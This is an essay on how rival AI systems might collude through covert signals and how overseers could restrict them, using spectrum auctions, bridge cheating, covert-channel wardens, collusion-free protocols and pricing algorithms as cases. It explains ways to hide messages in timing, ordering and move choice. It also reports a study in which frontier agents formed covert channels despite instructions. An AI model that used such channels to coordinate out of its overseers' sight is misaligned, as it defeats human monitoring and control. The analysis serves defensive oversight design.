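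The case ended in a 1994 consent decree that left airlines free to set their fares but restricted the fields. Airlines could no longer announce most fare increases in advance, and they could use codes only to convey the terms of the fare. An airline that wanted to propose an increase now had to charge the higher fare and risk losing customers until others followed.

The effect on prices may not have lasted. The economist Amalia Miller found in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010) that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. Perhaps the airlines learned to coordinate through the fares themselves. Removing costless signals makes proposals more expensive, but airlines still have many chances to send them because they make thousands of price changes.

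### Retaliation under the menu

The FCC's menu restricted how much firms could bid but not which licences they bid on. In the 2006 AWS-1 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid for a licence covering Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller firm, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. T-Mobile had never bid on Columbia before and never did again. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and stopped bidding on Hawaii.

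T-Mobile could have made these bids even if the menu had offered only one bid amount, because it could still have chosen which of the auction's 1,122 licences to bid on. The theory of repeated games explains why a threat like T-Mobile's can sustain a deal.

An auction in Germany shows that bidders can use the rule for raising bids to send a message. In October 1999 the government sold ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum, and Mannesmann and T-Mobile were the only strong bidders. Each new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10%. As the economist Paul Klemperer recounts in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 million gives almost exactly 20 million.

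T-Mobile read this as an offer for each company to take five blocks at 20 million. It bid 20 million on the first five and left the others alone, and the auction ended after two rounds. Both companies paid much less than they might have if they had competed for all ten.

Allowing only bids in whole millions would not have prevented this, because Mannesmann could have bid 18 million and the smallest permitted raise would still have been to 20 million. The meaning came from how two prices were related by a minimum raise that both firms knew. A menu with fixed steps contains many such relations, so a designer would have to look for them as well as count the options. It is also possible that the firms did not need the signal. Two well-informed bidders of similar strength could each have worked out that an equal split was better than a bidding war, as in the example with two identical licences.

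### Hiding the bidders' names

To retaliate, a firm has to know who outbid it and what that rival is trying to buy. In 2006 the FCC considered hiding this information in the AWS-1 auction. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, the two Republican commissioners worried about collusion, while the two Democrats did not want to override the industry without solid evidence, because a new rule might have unintended consequences.

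The FCC adopted a compromise proposed by Peter Cramton, who had co-written the study of code bidding and was now working for T-Mobile. Bidders' names would stay public if there was enough competition. The FCC measured competition by adding up the spectrum each bidder was eligible to pursue and dividing the total by the amount for sale. The threshold was 3 and the result was 3.04, so the auction went ahead with public names, and T-Mobile could see that Cavalier had outbid it for Hawaii.

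The FCC hid bidders' names in the 700 MHz auction of 2008. After each round it published only the standing high bid for each licence, and it revealed who had made each bid only after the auction ended. Verizon, Google and a coalition of public-interest groups supported the change. MetroPCS objected that small firms needed to see who else was bidding, because the presence of well-known companies reassured their lenders that a licence was worth the price. Cramton, this time writing for AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Alltel asked the FCC to reveal at least how much spectrum each bidder was still eligible to pursue.

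Bajari and Yeo searched both auctions for retaliation, using increasingly strict tests. Their main test counted a bout of retaliation when a firm lost a licence and soon afterwards bid on another that the rival clearly wanted and the firm had shown no interest in. It also required that there be only one plausible target and that the firm keep up the punishment as long as the rival kept bidding. They found 103 bouts in the AWS-1 auction and 67 in the 700 MHz auction. The strictest test also excluded cases in which the firm later bid on the same licence without provocation, which left 38 bouts in the AWS-1 auction and 17 in the 700 MHz auction.

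The fall is larger when measured per bid, because the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids. The rate fell from 6.4 bouts per thousand bids to 1.8 on the main test, and from 2.3 to 0.5 on the strictest test. But the FCC had also shortened the menu by then, so anonymity may not explain the whole fall.

The 67 remaining bouts are hard to interpret because firms that cannot see who outbid them should find it difficult to retaliate against the right rival. Either the firms guessed well, or many of these bouts were coincidences that fit the pattern. If they were coincidences, some of the 103 bouts in the earlier auction probably were too. Bajari and Yeo did not apply the same tests to an auction with free bids, so their figures do not show whether the menu reduced retaliation.

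Firms can also give up their anonymity on purpose. In Alberta's electricity market, generating companies offered blocks of power each hour at prices they chose, and the market operator published a report of all the offers, without names, about ten minutes after the hour ended. The province's market watchdog alleged in 2013 that some companies priced their blocks in distinctive patterns so that rivals would recognise them. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found that rivals could often identify particular companies from these patterns, and that one company's patterns were associated with higher prices. The province later stopped publishing the report.

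A menu and anonymity therefore support each other. NorthCoast's habit of ending its bids in 011 gave rivals no new information about who was bidding while the FCC was publishing names, but it would have identified the company in an anonymous auction with free bids. A menu with only a few permitted amounts makes it much harder for a company to identify itself through its bids.

Anonymity would help little in a conflict between two states, because each side would know that any move it did not make probably came from the other. The exceptions are actions that a third party could plausibly have taken, such as a cyberattack. The closer comparison is therefore the FCC's auctions with a menu of bids but no anonymity, in which T-Mobile could still threaten Cavalier.

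### What a bidder could do in 2026

The FCC's most recent sale was Auction 113, its first since its authority to auction spectrum lapsed in 2023. Bidding ended on June 23, 2026, and seven bidders won all 200 licences for about $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Seventeen companies had qualified, and the auction took 22 rounds, according to Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*.

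The rules appear in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025). Bidders no longer named the amounts by which prices rose. Before each round, the auction system announced a starting price and a top price for every licence. The top price was initially 10% above the starting price, and the FCC could vary the gap between 5% and 30%. If more than one firm still wanted the licence at the top price, that became the next starting price. For each licence, a bidder had these options:

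| Bidder's position | Permitted move | Price the bidder could name |
|---|---|---|
| Any bidder in round one | Ask for the licence | Only the minimum opening bid |
| Already in the running | Stay in | Only the top price |
| Already in the running | Drop out | The starting price, the top price or a rounded price between them |
| Not in the running | Ask to join | The same prices, but the choice only affected the order in which the system handled bids |

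A bidder could also leave a standing instruction to drop out at some higher price in a later round, and the FCC never published these instructions. Bidders could not withdraw a bid, or skip a round without losing eligibility. They had to stay active on at least 95% of the spectrum they were eligible for or lose the right to bid on some of it, so the rules came close to forcing them to act in every round.

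The FCC rounded the prices to stop bidders from sending messages in the last digits. Prices between the starting price and the top price had to be multiples of $10 below $10,000, of $100 up to $100,000, and of $1,000 above that. The FCC cited its 1998 ruling that signalling with these digits breaks its ban on communication between bidders. That ban covers indirect and implicit messages, and firms that break it can be fined or excluded from future auctions.

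After each round, everyone could see how many bidders wanted each licence, the price it had reached and its top price for the next round. Each bidder also learned which licences it could still win and how much spectrum it could still pursue. Until the auction ended, the FCC kept secret the bidders' names, their deposits and the licences they had registered an interest in.

These limits on what others could see removed more information than the rounding did. For example, if a licence had a starting price of $200,000 and a top price of $220,000, a bidder could drop out at any of 21 prices or stay in. A choice among those 22 options can carry about 4.5 bits. But if two or more rivals stayed in, the public price rose to $220,000 whatever exit price the bidder had named, and the others saw only that the number of bidders had fallen.

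The exit price became public when a bidder's departure left exactly one rival. In an example from the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), one of two remaining bidders drops out at $202,000, and that becomes the new price. A bidder in this position could have sent a message of up to 4.4 bits through its exit price, but only by giving up the licence, at least for that round.

Bidders could also still communicate by choosing which licences to bid for. The system made this riskier because it did not let the last bidder on a licence leave. A firm that bid for a rival's licence to punish the rival could have to buy it if the rival dropped out first.

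One commenter, Ravnitzky, warned the FCC that this might not be enough. In a small market with few bidders, a firm might use the change in the number of bidders and the price to guess who had joined. Ravnitzky suggested withholding the number of bidders until later in the auction or until it was over. Verizon replied that this would complicate the software and bidders' strategies.

The FCC agreed with Verizon and added that Ravnitzky had not shown that its existing rules had helped anyone collude. This lack of proof is a reasonable basis for keeping a familiar auction design, but it is weak evidence that bidders cannot signal covertly, since a well-hidden signal would leave little evidence. The concern would also be more serious in a conflict between two states, which has fewer participants than most of the markets Ravnitzky had in mind.

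## What do computer security methods add to a fixed menu?

The FCC's rounding rule stopped bidders from using digits that barely affected the price. Network security engineers use similar methods, which they call hardening. They rewrite details that serve no purpose, control when outputs appear, add random noise, or design systems so that each output has only one correct form.

A fixed menu needs computer security methods because it rarely specifies a move completely. Suppose package 3 on the 8-package menu is a patrol by four frigates. The ships can leave port in any of 24 orders. If the AI system also chooses the order, it can send another 4.6 bits on days when it picks that package, which is more than the 3 bits the menu itself allows.

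### Rewriting details that serve no purpose

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet starts with a header that gives details such as its destination and length. Some header bits are currently unused, so a program could hide data in them and the packet would still arrive. A traffic normaliser, which sits between a network and the outside world, sets those bits to zero. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) describes normalisers that also rearrange parts of the header. The equivalent for the patrol is a rule that ships always leave in order of hull number. That removes all 4.6 bits and has no drawback unless the order matters, for example because there is a minefield outside the harbour.

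In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a normaliser and introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for the people using a signal but too poor for a hidden message to survive. In a photograph, human eyesight sets that level, so a warden can add noise too faint for anyone to notice. Random noise in a packet header could break the connection, but published standards define what each header field does, so software can tell which bits it may change. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate some hidden channels in data with such definite rules.

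Military moves are more like photographs. No published standard states whether a fleet's formation matters, and the answer may depend on the weather or on what the enemy knows. A menu supplies such a standard. Once officials have written down the ships, route, speed and formation for package 3, officers can check the system's orders against that description and correct any detail the system had no authority to choose.

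Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed such wardens, argued for rewriting all traffic instead of searching it for suspicious messages, because substantial damage may occur before anyone reacts to an alarm. This argument seems even stronger for rival AI systems, which might need only one proposal and one reply to reach a deal.

Mazurczyk and colleagues point out that normalisers can slow down legitimate traffic and that their rules rarely change, so two programs can find the fields a normaliser leaves alone and hide messages in them. They propose a "dynamic warden" that periodically switches to a different random selection of rules. In their experiments, hidden messages took longer to get through a dynamic warden than an ordinary one, with a similar processor load. A government that approves one package a day has little need for this, since its staff have time to apply every rule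 to each package.

### Blurring the clock

Besides fixing when outputs appear, computer scientists have tried making time itself harder to measure.

Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel, the most trusted layer of an operating system, for its VAX computers. The kernel had to stop programs with secret data from leaking that data to programs without clearance. But when several processors shared one connection to memory, a program on one processor could slow down a program on another, which created a covert channel of more than 1,000 bits per second.

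The company's defence was fuzzy time, which Hu, one of its engineers, described as a collection of techniques for adding noise to every clock a program can use. A program has to measure time accurately to notice small delays, so the kernel held back all events that could serve as clocks, such as timer signals and the arrival of data from a disk, and released them together at irregular intervals averaging 20 milliseconds.

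Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains that this cut the signals the receiving program could get from 1,000 or more per second to about 50. Using a wider variety of signals would do little to help the sender, because a channel that carries one bit per signal would need about a million distinguishable signals to make up for a twentyfold cut in speed. Each processor also had its own irregular clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver was taking its measurements.

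A menu with a fixed daily release also slows the signals, but it gives both sides a common schedule, which may make coordination easier. A government could instead release its moves at times officials draw by lot. The system would still have no control over the timing, and its rival could not predict the next move. But its allies could not predict it either, and military operations often depend on people knowing the timing in advance.

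It is hard to say how well fuzzy time worked. According to Gray, Hu's team put the remaining rate at under ten bits per second because that was the fastest their own test programs could manage. Gray objects that this test shows only that the channel can carry *at least* that much, and that a better program might send more. He tried to calculate the true capacity but could not. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, though not necessarily through the memory connection that Hu's team had tested. Governments that test their AI systems face a worse version of this problem, because the system may be better at finding ways to signal than its testers are.

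Fuzzy time reduced processor performance by only 5–6% on benchmarks. Gray notes that nobody had reported the effect on response times, which must have grown longer because each request and each reply had to wait for the next tick. Programs that control machinery in real time might not be able to use fuzzy time.

Gray proposed switching the memory connection at random between a normal mode and a secure mode, in which one processor cannot slow another. The share of time in secure mode sets an exact trade-off between speed and leakage, and using secure mode all the time closes the channel. A government could likewise decide at random each morning whether its AI system picks the day's package or officials follow a schedule they wrote in advance. If the system picks on half the days, an 8-package menu carries at most 1.5 bits a day on average, even if the rival can tell which days the system picked.

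### Hiding how long a decision took

The time a system takes to reply can also carry information. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers an unclassified computer that sends data to a classified one. The unclassified computer needs confirmation that each message has arrived, but the classified computer could leak data through the timing of its confirmations.

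The Pump is a trusted device that sits between the sender and the secret computer. It stores each incoming message, confirms receipt itself and passes the message on when the secret computer is ready. If its storage fills up, the sender has to wait for the secret computer to make room, and the timing of that wait would again leak information. The Pump therefore adds random delays to its confirmations, which barely reduce performance when nobody is trying to leak anything.

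Staff at a foreign ministry could similarly acknowledge every proposal from the rival on the next working day and send the AI system's answer with the weekly round of replies. The rival would then learn nothing from how long the system took to produce its answer.

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, developed a more general method. They wrap any source of outputs in a mitigator, which delays the outputs so that their timing carries only a bounded amount of information. The designer can choose the bound, but a lower bound means worse performance. In one common version, the mitigator predicts when an output will be ready and doubles the waiting time if the prediction proves too short. Suppose a ministry can release a reply only after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours, and uses the first of these times at which the reply is ready. The delay then carries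 at most 2.3 bits, compared with up to 9.9 if the ministry could release the reply at any minute within those 16 hours.

This kind of bound can hide large differences between cases. Wei, Harris and colleagues, in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify which of 200 websites a browser had opened from how long the site took to load. With the doubling method, the right site was among the eavesdropper's top three guesses 10.7% of the time on average, but for nearly 9% of the sites it was among them over 90% of the time. Sites were especially exposed if their loading times fell close to a point where the wait doubled.

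These leaks were accidental, and a system that deliberately chose its timing could presumably convey at least as much information. A single daily deadline avoids the problem as long as a default package goes out whenever the system misses the deadline. Without a default, the system could also signal by being late.

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the "Orange Book", included guidelines on how much leakage to tolerate. They treated covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At 1 bit per second, a system could propose a division of the 30 contested regions in half a minute, or send a year's worth of messages from the 8-package menu in 18 minutes.

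The guidelines made more sense for someone trying to steal large files than for two systems trying to make a deal. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) proposed a small message criterion, which also accounts for the harm a short message can do.

### Adding noise

An overseer who cannot remove a choice can sometimes make it unreliable. Suppose the system chooses between a northern and a southern patrol, and before the order goes out a random device swaps the two with probability p. If the system would otherwise use both routes equally often, the choice carries at most

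1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. With no swaps this is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 bits if the device swaps 10% of the orders, to 0.19 if it swaps 25%, and to zero if it swaps half.

The rival cannot tell which patrols the device has swapped, so the system has to spread its message over more patrols to correct the errors. The regional proposal took 30 patrols without noise, but it needs at least 57 when the device swaps 10% of them and at least 159 when it swaps 25%.

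Swapping does no harm if the two straits are equally good, but then the government might as well toss a fair coin, which removes the whole bit. If the choice matters, each swap makes the government do the wrong thing. A coastguard that swaps "inspect" and "let through" for one ship in ten will let through a tenth of the ships its system had correctly flagged for weapons. Using noise on a decision about whether to raise the alert level of nuclear forces would be reckless.

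Partial noise is therefore most useful for choices where a mistake does only a little harm. The first few swaps are also the most effective. Swapping 1% of the orders removes 0.08 bits per order, or 8 bits per swap, while swapping 25% removes 0.81 bits per order, or only about 3 bits per swap.

Noise could also stop two systems from making contact at all. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, studied senders and receivers who do not yet share a secret key. They found that the number of errors needed to block a hidden message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the data that conceals it. A million symbols might need around a thousand errors, or 0.1%. A warden who adds these errors can therefore postpone first contact indefinitely while hardly disturbing legitimate traffic.

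This result is encouraging if rival systems have no shared key, but it does not apply if they have one, and background knowledge from similar training might serve as one. The result is also less useful when there are few decisions. The square root of 100 is 10, so by the same rough estimate, blocking a message hidden in 100 patrols might mean swapping 10% of them.

### Leaving only one correct answer

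The treaty sensor that Simmons described could leak one bit because two different ciphertexts decrypted to the same reading. Many digital signature schemes have the same weakness. They use a random number for each signature, so one message can have many valid signatures, and the signer can choose one that carries hidden data. Other schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, which leaves the signer nothing to choose, and anyone can check that the signature is the right one.

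A government could apply this idea to the ties that a fixed menu cannot exclude in advance, by writing a rule that settles them as they arise. For example, the rule could be that the patrol goes north if the forecast wave heights in the two straits differ by less than half a metre. Officials can apply the rule themselves and reject any other order.

The forecast has to come from a source other than the AI system. Otherwise, the system could choose the strait by slightly changing the forecast wave height. Running the system twice and comparing the answers would not solve this, because the system could send the same signal both times.

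*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) shows how much unique outputs can achieve. It considers people playing a game like poker over a network without a trusted dealer. Their computers can use cryptography to deal the cards and keep each hand private, but this requires random numbers, and two cheats can hide messages in anything random. With enough randomness, nobody can detect the messages, so the researchers' solution is to prevent them, in two stages.

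1. The players' computers generate all the randomness they will need before the game begins. Cheats can still hide messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can tell each other only things they could have discussed before sitting down.
2. During the game itself, each computer has exactly one valid message to send for each action its player chooses. It also proves to the others that the message is valid, without revealing the player's cards. If it sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

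The method also needs physical envelopes. If one cheat knew the secret key that another cheat's computer uses for its proofs, the proofs could leak information. At the end of the first stage, every player therefore seals a random string for each other player in an envelope, and they all put their envelopes on the table before anyone opens one. Each secret key depends on these strings, so one honest player is enough to keep the cheats from knowing each other's keys.

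Lepinski and colleagues proved that this works for any game with a finite number of players and stages in which everyone sees every action. They assume that players have no other way to communicate during the game, and that certain mathematical functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. They also proved that some games have no collusion-free protocol if any one of the envelopes, the finite length or the visible actions is missing. Ordinary poker has such a protocol because everyone sees which of their cards a player exchanges, but there is none for a version in which the others learn only how many cards the player exchanged. So secrecy does not always make collusion harder, though hiding bidders' names probably did in the FCC's auctions.

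The players can still collude by agreeing on a strategy in advance, coughing, or timing their messages precisely. They can also communicate through their moves, because a poker player has to bet or fold and an accomplice sees which. Lepinski and colleagues call this "game-intrinsic" communication and do not try to prevent it, since the game can't be played without it. An AI system's choice of package can carry information in the same way as a bet.

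*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues) replaces the envelopes with a mediator that turns every message into a fresh, random-looking one before passing it on. A participant can still send one bit by quitting, because the others find out at the end that somebody quit. In an earlier design, they also learned when it happened, which would reveal about 10 bits in a protocol of 1,000 rounds.

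Alwen and colleagues mention an Israeli health fund that ran an auction in a similar way. It put the bidding insurance companies in separate rooms, searched their representatives for phones, and had an auctioneer walk from room to room to collect the bids. This works only if the mediator, here the auctioneer, is honest, since a dishonest one can carry messages between the participants. Two hostile states might struggle to find a mediator they both trusted, and a mediator could not disguise a fleet that a satellite can see.

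### What happened at the bridge table

Rewriting details, standardising times and settling ties remove only variation that has little or no effect on the task. To reduce variation that the task depends on, a government has to add noise or shorten the menu, and both can lead to worse decisions.

Contract bridge shows the difference. Two pairs of partners compete, and before playing their cards, the players take turns making calls in an auction. There are only 38 legal calls: 35 bids, plus pass, double and redouble. Partners agree in advance what their calls mean and use them to describe their cards to each other. Each call can carry up to 5.2 bits, and the organisers don't want to remove this communication, because the auction would be pointless without it.

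The organisers do want to stop partners from communicating in any other way. When players spoke their calls, their partners could hear confidence or doubt in their voices. Bidding boxes, which a Swedish inventor introduced in 1962, replaced speech with printed cards. From 1975, top tournaments also placed a screen diagonally across the table so that partners could not see each other during the auction. A tray carries two players' calls under the screen at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them hesitated. At the first world championship with screens, two Italian players were accused of foot-tapping under the table.

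Several new accusations followed in 2015. A Swedish player, Per-Ola Cullin, suggested that Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz of Israel were signalling by where they placed the board, the tray-like holder for the cards. They denied cheating, but in 2016 the European Bridge League banned them for five years and barred them from ever playing together in its events.

Another case concerned Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, the world's two highest-ranked bridge players, who played for Monaco. The evidence appears in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018). Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of their matches and noticed that they placed some cards vertically and others horizontally. She thought that leading a card vertically meant the player held an unseen ace, king or queen in that suit.

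An American professional checked a slightly extended version of this code against ten matches, and it correctly predicted the direction of 82 of the 85 leads. A statistician for the European Bridge League then examined 112 leads from all 13 matches and put the odds of such close agreement occurring by chance at 1 in 675 billion billion.

The players denied the accusation. Their experts objected that some cards lay diagonally, and that the investigators had tested the code on the same matches that suggested it. Someone who tries enough codes will eventually find one that fits. Another of the League's statisticians replied that even if people had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit so well was less than 1 in 100 million.

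The League banned the pair, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the decision in January 2018. Most of the panel found that the League had not proved the exchange of information to the required standard. In the extract in the European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018), the panel adds that this does not mean the players were innocent, and acknowledges that a code is hard to establish when so many gestures and sounds could serve as signs.

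An overseer of AI systems would face the same difficulty, with far more data to search and far more possible codes. Preventing such signals is easier than proving that they occurred. The direction of a card has no effect on a game of bridge, so a computer that displayed every card the same way would have prevented the dispute. However, bridge partners are openly on the same side and can agree on a code before they play, so the scandals show how people use spare variation when they already have a code, not how easily rivals could establish one.

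### A current design for AI agents

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to AI agents. It is a proposal from the Chinese technology company Tencent for an operating system designed on the assumption that an attacker may have taken complete control of the agent. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the data it needs, the websites it will contact and where it will send its results. The operating system then gives it only the functions needed for what the manifest lists. For example, an agent whose manifest does not mention the internet gets no function for connecting to it.

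This is a menu of actions for software. Zhao and colleagues list four covert channels that they cannot completely close: the time between an agent's requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a particular request, and its choice among acceptable summaries, wordings or orderings.

In their countermeasures, the system releases requests in fixed time windows and sends outputs in blocks of equal size. If an output is too short to fill a block, a gateway outside the agent fills the rest with random data, because the agent could hide a message in padding it chose itself. For sensitive work, the agent has to fill in a template or pick from a list of permitted values. Limits on how often it can act reduce any remaining capacity for covert messages.

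The design also deals with harmful combinations of permitted actions. An agent might be allowed to fetch a document, summarise it, save the summary and send a message. Each step looks harmless, but together they could send confidential data to an outsider. AgenticOS therefore tracks where data came from and can require a person's approval before it leaves. A government would likewise need to check combinations of military moves, because several modest deployments can add up to a threat or an offer.

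With AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues aim to make the remaining channels too slow to exploit in practice, but their design is conceptual and they do not measure how much information those channels could carry. They expect the extra checks to slow the system down, and existing software would need changes to run on it. The design also relies on one owner who controls the whole machine, and two hostile states would not share such an owner.

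A strict version of this for the 8-package menu would give the AI system a form with one box for the package number. Officials would keep the system's explanation private, fill in every other detail from the written description, and carry out the order at the usual time. The rival would see only which package the system picked, and that choice could still carry up to 3 bits a day.

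## What can rivals still agree on by choosing from the menu?

Whether 3 bits a day are enough for a cartel depends on what its members need to tell each other. *Algorithmic collusion*, a research review by Dorner (2021), describes how firms agree on a strategy and then stabilise it by watching each other and punishing anyone who deviates. For rival AI systems, it helps to separate finding a plan from settling its terms, because finding a plan takes far less communication.

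| Task | Example | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a plan | Picking one of eight kinds of deal that both systems have thought of | 3 |
| Agreeing on terms | Deciding who gets each of 30 regions | 30 |
| Policing the deal | Seeing whether the rival has kept to it | At most 1 per round |

Each side can easily watch the other's moves to check whether it is keeping an agreement. If one system sends troops into a region it had conceded, the other can see the breach without receiving a message.

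### Policing a deal with two options

Suppose the menu has only two items. Each day, each system either presses its government's advantage or goes easy on the other side. If both go easy, each gets 3 points towards its own goals, and if both press, each gets 1. If one presses while the other goes easy, the one that presses gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On any single day, whatever the other system does, a system gets more points by pressing, but both get more if they both go easy than if they both press.

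The deal can survive if the game continues. Suppose each system plays grim trigger, which means it goes easy until the other presses, then always presses. A system that breaks the deal gains 2 points that day, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 points on every later day.

Whether breaking the deal pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a point tomorrow is worth compared with a point today. If δ is 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points in total, while breaking it is worth 5 + 9 = 14. If δ is 0.3, keeping it is worth 4.3 and breaking it 5.4. The two are equal when

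δ = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

A system that values tomorrow's payoff at more than half of today's will therefore keep the deal if it expects the other to do the same. That requires little patience from a system whose goals stretch over years. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If both sides press for two days after a breach and then go easy again, the deal holds for any discount factor above 0.62.

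Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse two sellers who can each choose only a high price or a low one. They also consider a rival that may fail to notice a breach. If it notices with probability p, the threshold in the example above becomes

δ = 2 / (2 + 2p).

The threshold is 0.5 if the rival always detects a breach, 0.67 if it detects half of them, and 0.91 if it detects one in ten. Two patient systems might therefore keep an agreement even if they often miss each other's breaches.

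The folk theorem generalises this result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including ones that leave each player better off than the worst the others can impose on it. T-Mobile's retaliation against Cavalier under the FCC's menu could have supported such an outcome. But the theorem shows only which outcomes could last, not which one the players will reach. Two systems could get stuck pressing every day, because that is also stable.

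The random swaps described in the previous section would make it harder for the systems to police a deal, as well as to send messages. If a device independently swaps each side's move one day in ten, 19% of the days on which both systems meant to go easy will look like breaches. Under grim trigger, the deal would collapse after about five days on average. The systems would need a more forgiving strategy, which also gives each of them more room to cheat.

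### Short messages that do the damage

Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that has zero capacity but can still carry any message without error. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Capacity measures the long-run average rate, which falls towards zero, but the first 4 bits still arrive within 15 ticks. They also mention another zero-capacity channel, which carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

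Their small message criterion addresses this problem by accounting for the message a sender might want to get through, including its length and how accurately it would arrive, as well as capacity.

Suppose a government gives its system a two-item menu and doubles the wait after every move, starting at one day. Proposing a complete division of the 30 regions would then take about 2.9 million years, but a 5-bit proposal would take 31 days. So the government needs to know whether any dangerous proposal fits into 5 bits.

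Rival systems can agree on a division of territory in a few choices if both have the same short list of divisions in mind. There are about a billion ways to divide 30 regions between two sides, but most are patchworks that nobody would want to defend. If the regions lie in a row from north to south, and each side expects to keep its own end, only 29 divisions have a single border. Picking one of those takes five bits, which the 8-package menu can carry in two days, compared with ten days to pick from all the possible divisions.

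### Codes that nobody negotiated

Two parties can have the same short list of options in mind without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, options that parties expect each other to choose because they stand out.

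Schelling thought that focal points also helped to limit wars. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other's troops. He argued that "no gas" was an easier limit to settle on than "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivers and existing borders can serve as limits in the same way.

Rivals may be able to agree on a focal point without exchanging messages. If each system expects the other to accept the current front line, it can show acceptance by stopping there. But rivals may disagree about which point stands out. An equal split by area, an equal split by population and the current front line are all natural choices, and they may favour different sides. Schelling's subjects did not have this conflict because they only wanted to meet.

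AI systems might find it easier than people to guess what a rival will consider obvious, because many of them learned from much the same text. That text includes a lot of game theory. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, suggest that it may also include court cases about price-fixing and academic papers on collusion, such as their own. Two systems trained on accounts of price wars and retaliation have both learned a plan before they interact. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, report that some frontier agents without a code agreed in advance formed covert channels by working together on a task, even though they were told to keep the information confidential.

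Players who share a code can convey a lot of information with a few legal moves. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can give another player a hint only by pointing out all of that player's cards of one colour or one number. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), Christopher Cox and colleagues devised a five-player strategy that uses one hint to advise the other four players at once.

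Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible actions. The strategy numbers these from 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out the best action for each of the other four hands, adds up the numbers of those actions, and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a player can give any of the four others a hint about either colour or number, so the player can communicate the remainder to everyone by choosing which kind to give.

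For example, suppose the best actions are 2, 5, 7 and 1. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the hint is 7. The player who should take action 5 sees the other three hands and works out that their actions add up to 2 + 7 + 1 = 10. Of the numbers from 0 to 7, only 5 can be added to 10 to leave a remainder of 7. The other three players can work out their own actions in the same way, so a single 3-bit hint gives each of four players 3 bits of advice.

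The strategy stays within the capacity limit, because someone who could not see any of the cards would learn only 3 bits. It works because each player already knows every part of the sum except their own. If a state replaced one AI adviser with separate advisers for its navy, air force, treasury and diplomats, a single move by a rival could in principle tell each of them something different. But Hanabi players agree on the numbering before the game, and rival systems would have to arrive at an equally elaborate code on their own.

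### What pricing programs do

Experiments with pricing programs test whether rivals can settle on a plan and enforce it without an agreed code. In most of these experiments, two or more sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time and then see the results. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

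*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the classic study. Its sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation and updates one entry at a time. The sellers chose from 15 prices, so each move carried at most 3.9 bits, and their memory covered only the previous round. That gave 225 situations and a table of 3,375 entries.

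The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. Each program also learned to punish the other temporarily for cutting its price, after which both gradually returned to the higher price. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one move a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, so two defence systems could not learn to collude in this way from each other's actual moves.

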